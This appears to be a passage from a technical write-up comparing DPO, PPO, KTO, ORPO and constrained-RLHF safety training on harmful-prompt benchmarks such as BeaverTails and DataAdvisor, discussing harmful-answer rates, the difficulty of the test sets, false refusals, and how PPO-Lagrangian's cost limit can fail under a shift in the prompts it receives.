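DPO was safer than plain PPO on BeaverTails by 6.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points if we treat the two samples as independent. On DataAdvisor the two were nearly equal, though at a temperature of 0.1 only 0.4% of PPO's answers were harmful, compared with 2.6% of DPO's. These results contradict any general claim that DPO fails on new prompts because its data are fixed. KTO and ORPO did much worse on the new prompts, so the choice of offline loss matters too.

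BeaverTails is only a mild test of how the methods handle unfamiliar prompts, since it comes from the same research group as PKU-SafeRLHF and covers the same kinds of harm. The PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts were also unusually easy, because Janiak and colleagues kept only those for which both stored responses were safe. Even before any preference training, the SFT model's harmful rate was three times as high on BeaverTails as on PKU-SafeRLHF, so part of every method's decline comes from harder prompts.

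One way to allow for this is to measure the share of the SFT model's harmful answers that each method removed. DPO removed 92% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 81% on BeaverTails, while plain PPO removed 73% and 69%. PPO's share fell slightly less between the two sets, but DPO's was larger on both.

Janiak and colleagues also used PPO's reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from the SFT model. With this method, 73.9% of answers on DataAdvisor were harmful, compared with 2.0% after PPO training. The SFT model probably produced too few safe answers to choose from, whereas training taught the policy to refuse prompts it would normally have answered. DPO achieved almost the same reduction without generating any responses during training, so learning to refuse new prompts doesn't require an online method.

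Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model, because false refusals rose steeply when it moved further away. A looser penalty might have made PPO safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't measure how much the results would change with another training seed.

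DPO's good result also depended on the base model. When Janiak and colleagues trained Qwen2 with the same offline methods, DPO's harmful rate was 42.4% on BeaverTails and 42.1% on DataAdvisor. KTO's rates were 16.9% and 15.8%, reversing the order found with LLaMA. They didn't run PPO on Qwen2, so it is unclear whether online training would have been more consistent.

PPO-Lagrangian can exceed its cost limit on new prompts because it sets λ using the average cost on its training prompts. Suppose half of those prompts are harmless, with an average cost of −8, and half are risky, with an average cost of 2. The average across all of them is −3, which meets the stricter of Safe RLHF's limits. If users then send only risky prompts, the average rises to 2, although neither the model nor λ has changed. We can't detect this problem from plain PPO's results, because plain PPO has no cost limit.

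XSTest provides a small direct comparison of SafeDPO and Safe RLHF outside the training dataset. The DataAdvisor prompts would make a good larger test, especially with several seeds for each method.
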